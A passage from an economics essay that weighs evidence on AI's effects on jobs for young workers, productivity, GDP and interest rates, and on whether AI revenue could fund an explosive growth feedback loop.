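Anthropic's own figures show the same pattern, but more extremely. According to Mint, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Revenue per employee rose 4.7-fold over a year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and revenue depends on chips as well as staff. Still, Anthropic had reported only an eightfold increase in code for the previous quarter, using a somewhat different baseline. Revenue did not jump as the code figure did, which suggests that the amount of code is now a very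 poor measure of the value of the work.

### Young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford. They use payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers, to compare workers of different ages in occupations more or less exposed to AI. In 2025 they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to others. Their August 2026 update puts it 19 per cent below that of their peers, but the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

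A causal link is plausible, because beginners often do the routine, well-specified work that AI does best. The dispute is largely about timing, because the gap began to open in late 2022, when ChatGPT was new and few employers could have reorganised around it. Interest rates were also rising sharply, and technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The Stanford researchers try to remove such influences by comparing workers within the same firm, but a firm short of money may stop hiring juniors first. The later widening of the gap is harder to attribute to the events of 2022.

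Humlum and Vestergaard reached a different result in Denmark, where they linked workers' answers about chatbot use to official records of their pay and hours. About two years after ChatGPT appeared, the average effect on pay and hours was close to zero. Their study covers every age group in the occupations they chose, so it could miss losses concentrated among beginners. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were also much weaker than the agents of 2026.

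Both results could be right. Suppose young people in highly exposed jobs make up 2 per cent of a country's workforce. If employment in that group fell by 19 per cent, total employment would fall by less than 0.4 per cent, even if none of those affected found other work. Economists would struggle to distinguish that from an ordinary fluctuation.

### Productivity and GDP

Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI's measured contribution to GDP was still small relative to its measured capabilities. This is unsurprising given AI companies' revenue. A one-year rise of $100 billion in their sales would add less than 0.1 percentage points to world GDP growth, even if every dollar counted as new value added.

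GDP growth could also be misleading in the other direction. Building a data centre adds to GDP as soon as the work is done, whether or not anyone finds a good use for the computers. An investment boom can therefore raise a country's growth without making its offices and factories more productive. Imported chips are subtracted, however, so much of the boost to GDP goes to the countries that make them.

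Estimates of AI's future effect on productivity differ widely, even when economists start from similar amounts of automation. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI could profitably take on about 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7 per cent over the whole decade.

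Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach a very different conclusion in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In their model, automating 8 per cent of tasks in every sector would double the economy's growth rate, and automating 13 per cent would be enough for explosive growth. The effect of automating so few tasks is much larger because the model includes the feedback loops through investment and research. Automating a task in chip research counts for about ten times as much in the model as automating one in ordinary production, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in that field.

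Acemoglu leaves these loops out, so his estimate is a poor guide to a world in which AI does research. But the 13 per cent threshold depends on the generous assumption that tasks are fairly easy to substitute for one another, so that work only people can do never holds back the rest. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important in the economics of AI. To make up for them, AI would have to keep taking over new tasks quickly enough. They add that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

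The 13 per cent is also not comparable with the Census Bureau's 22 per cent. If a fifth of firms used AI and each automated a twentieth of its tasks, AI would be doing 1 per cent of the work.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson suggest why a valuable technology might at first seem to achieve nothing. To benefit from it, firms have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and clean up their data. This work is an investment because its benefits last for years, but statisticians mostly treat it as an ordinary cost. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, falling while firms invest and rising when the benefits arrive.

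Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of output, and it moves 10 of them to reorganising the business around AI. The other 90 make 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the reorganisation is also useful output that nobody counts. Two years later the reorganisation is complete, and all 100 workers are back in production, making 120 units. Measured productivity is now a third higher than it was during the reorganisation. That increase exaggerates AI's direct contribution, because part of it is a return on the earlier reorganisation work.

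The three economists calculated that counting this hidden investment for computer hardware and software would make the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 15.9 per cent higher than the official measure.

Weak productivity figures are a poor defence of AI even though they fit the J-curve, because they also fit a technology that does not do much. Hidden investment should leave some traces, such as staff time spent on redesigning work or bills from consultants. The flat profit figures in McKinsey's survey would be more encouraging if there were also evidence that the companies were spending heavily on reorganisation. Narayanan observes that firms have barely begun to adapt, which is evidence against a large hidden investment so far, though firms could still make one later.

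### Benefits that nobody pays for

GDP also leaves out most of what people gain from free or cheap services. Only about 8.5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, according to PYMNTS. If someone who uses the free version would have to be paid $20 a month to give it up, the service is worth $240 a year to that person, but their use adds nothing to GDP beyond what advertisers pay.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues measured benefits of this kind in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), using online experiments in which people chose between keeping AI chatbots and receiving money to go without them. Cunningham and colleagues report that the benefit to consumers was substantially larger than the companies' revenue. Choices in an experiment may not match what people would do if they lost chatbots permanently, and people who can easily switch to search engines may overstate the loss.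 The broad result is still credible because many people use chatbots often without paying.

These benefits are a good reason not to judge AI by GDP alone. They matter less to the argument about an intelligence explosion, because they contribute to the feedback loop only if a company turns them into subscription or advertising revenue that can pay for chips. OpenAI's advertising revenue recently reached an annualised $3 billion.

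### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether improvements in computing would push the economy past a point where growth speeds up without limit. In his framework, the outcome depends on how easily cheap computing can replace everything else.

Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth of what it was, relative to other goods. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, people buy so much more computing that spending on it rises tenfold relative to other spending. If the elasticity is 0.5, relative spending on computing falls by about two thirds, and the economy increasingly depends on whatever has not become cheaper. The fast-improving sector can come to dominate the economy and pull up overall growth only if substitution is easy.

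Nordhaus then looked for signs of this in American data. If a singularity were approaching, spending should shift towards information goods, productivity growth should speed up, capital should earn a rising share of income at the expense of labour, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Most of his tests came out negative. The shares of capital in income and of information technology in capital were rising, but so slowly that any singularity would be many decades away.

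*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows why capital's share of income is worth watching. If machines can do all the work, labour's share falls towards zero and growth accelerates. The steady growth rate is the rate of technological improvement divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that cannot accumulate, such as labour and land. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year and capital earns a third of income, the economy grows by about 1.5 per cent a year. In one of the paper's cases, land and other fixed resources earn 5 per cent of income and capital earns the other 95 per cent, so the same rate of improvement produces growth of 20 per cent a year.

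Investment plans for 2026 suggest that information technology's share of capital is now rising faster than when Nordhaus did his work. Evidence from firms does not yet show the acceleration in productivity that he was looking for.

His tests have three weaknesses. They use past behaviour to judge how well machines can replace people, and a new model that can do a whole job could change that within months. Other things can move the same figures. For example, capital's share of income rises if a few dominant companies charge higher prices. And because the tests use data for a whole economy, they would miss an explosion that began inside one laboratory. A failed test is good evidence that the economy has not been transformed, but weak evidence that it won't be in the following year.

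### What interest rates might reveal

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish look for evidence of what people expect from AI, rather than evidence of its effects. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they argue that long-term interest rates after inflation would already be high if people expected AI to transform the world soon. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to save. Both groups would lend only at higher rates.

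A simplified version of the standard equation is

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption + yearly risk of catastrophe

where θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1 per cent, θ equal to 1, expected growth of 2 per cent and no risk of catastrophe, the rate is 3 per cent. If everyone became certain that growth would be 30 per cent, it would rise to 31 per cent. Even a 10 per cent chance of such growth next year would raise the rate on a one-year loan to about 5.5 per cent.

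Trammell and Korinek describe another route to the same result. In a fully automated economy, the interest rate has to match the return on owning machines. If a machine can build 0.3 of another machine in a year, its owner earns 30 per cent, and nobody who could buy one would lend money at 3 per cent.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in early 2023, when long-term real interest rates were low. They concluded from this that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within about 30 years. The test is appealing because investors lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a stronger reason than survey respondents to think carefully.

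One objection is that investors may not have thought about it. A pension fund that had foreseen the AI boom in 2019 would have bought Nvidia shares, and few did. Someone who expects a catastrophe also has little reason to bet on higher interest rates, because the profit would arrive when it was of no use. Fear of losing jobs to AI could push rates down, because workers would save more as a precaution. And if most of the gains went to a few rich shareholders, ordinary savers would not expect to become richer.

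Bond yields were rising in the autumn of 2026, and Cyprus Mail reports that higher borrowing costs were making investors nervous about AI companies. The rise is weak evidence that markets had begun to take the prospect of transformative AI seriously, although Chow and his co-authors would expect yields to rise if they had. Yields on ordinary bonds also rise with expected inflation and government borrowing. AI companies and their suppliers are also borrowing on a huge scale, which can push up rates even if most lenders expect growth to stay normal. Long-dated inflation-protected bonds would provide a cleaner test, because expected inflation is less likely to explain a rise in their yields.

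### Paying for the loop while GDP barely changes

These data support people who expect the economy to change first. AI earns a lot of money well before it can do everything, as they predicted, and more firms adopt it every month. The lack of an effect on output does not refute their view, because in Christiano's simple model AI adds only about 2 per cent to total output in the first year of a four-year doubling.

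But the revenue comes from a narrower range of work than their view requires. Much of Anthropic's growth came from Claude Code, and programmers are a small part of the workforce. Broad automation should bring large sales to hospitals, shops and builders, and then higher output per worker in those industries. Surveys of firms show early adoption there but very little increase in output per worker.

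An acceleration may also not require a large economic effect, because the feedback loop through money can run on a single company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that better models are already helping companies afford more chips and data.

Anthropic's accounts show that in the third quarter its customers paid for about 97 per cent of its operating costs, including research, while its sales were running at less than 0.06 per cent of world output. A company ten times as large could pay for ten times as much research and still make up a very small share of world GDP. OpenAI depends much more on investors, who can keep the loop going for as long as they expect future profits.

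How strongly the loop responds to better models is uncertain. GPT-6.2 was much better than OpenAI's earlier models at predicting text, but users gave it a mixed reception, and unnamed people familiar with the matter blamed it for much of the stall in revenue. Two months at one company prove very little, but they do show that a technical improvement doesn't always bring in more money, at least not straight away.

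If the four cloud companies' investment kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029, equal to about 3.4 per cent of world output in 2025. Construction on that scale would be obvious in GDP figures even if AI had not made anyone more productive, and lenders would by then want evidence of customer demand. Company revenue and investors' money could therefore fund the loop for perhaps a few years before it needed a much larger share of the economy, and an explosion driven by software could begin within that time.
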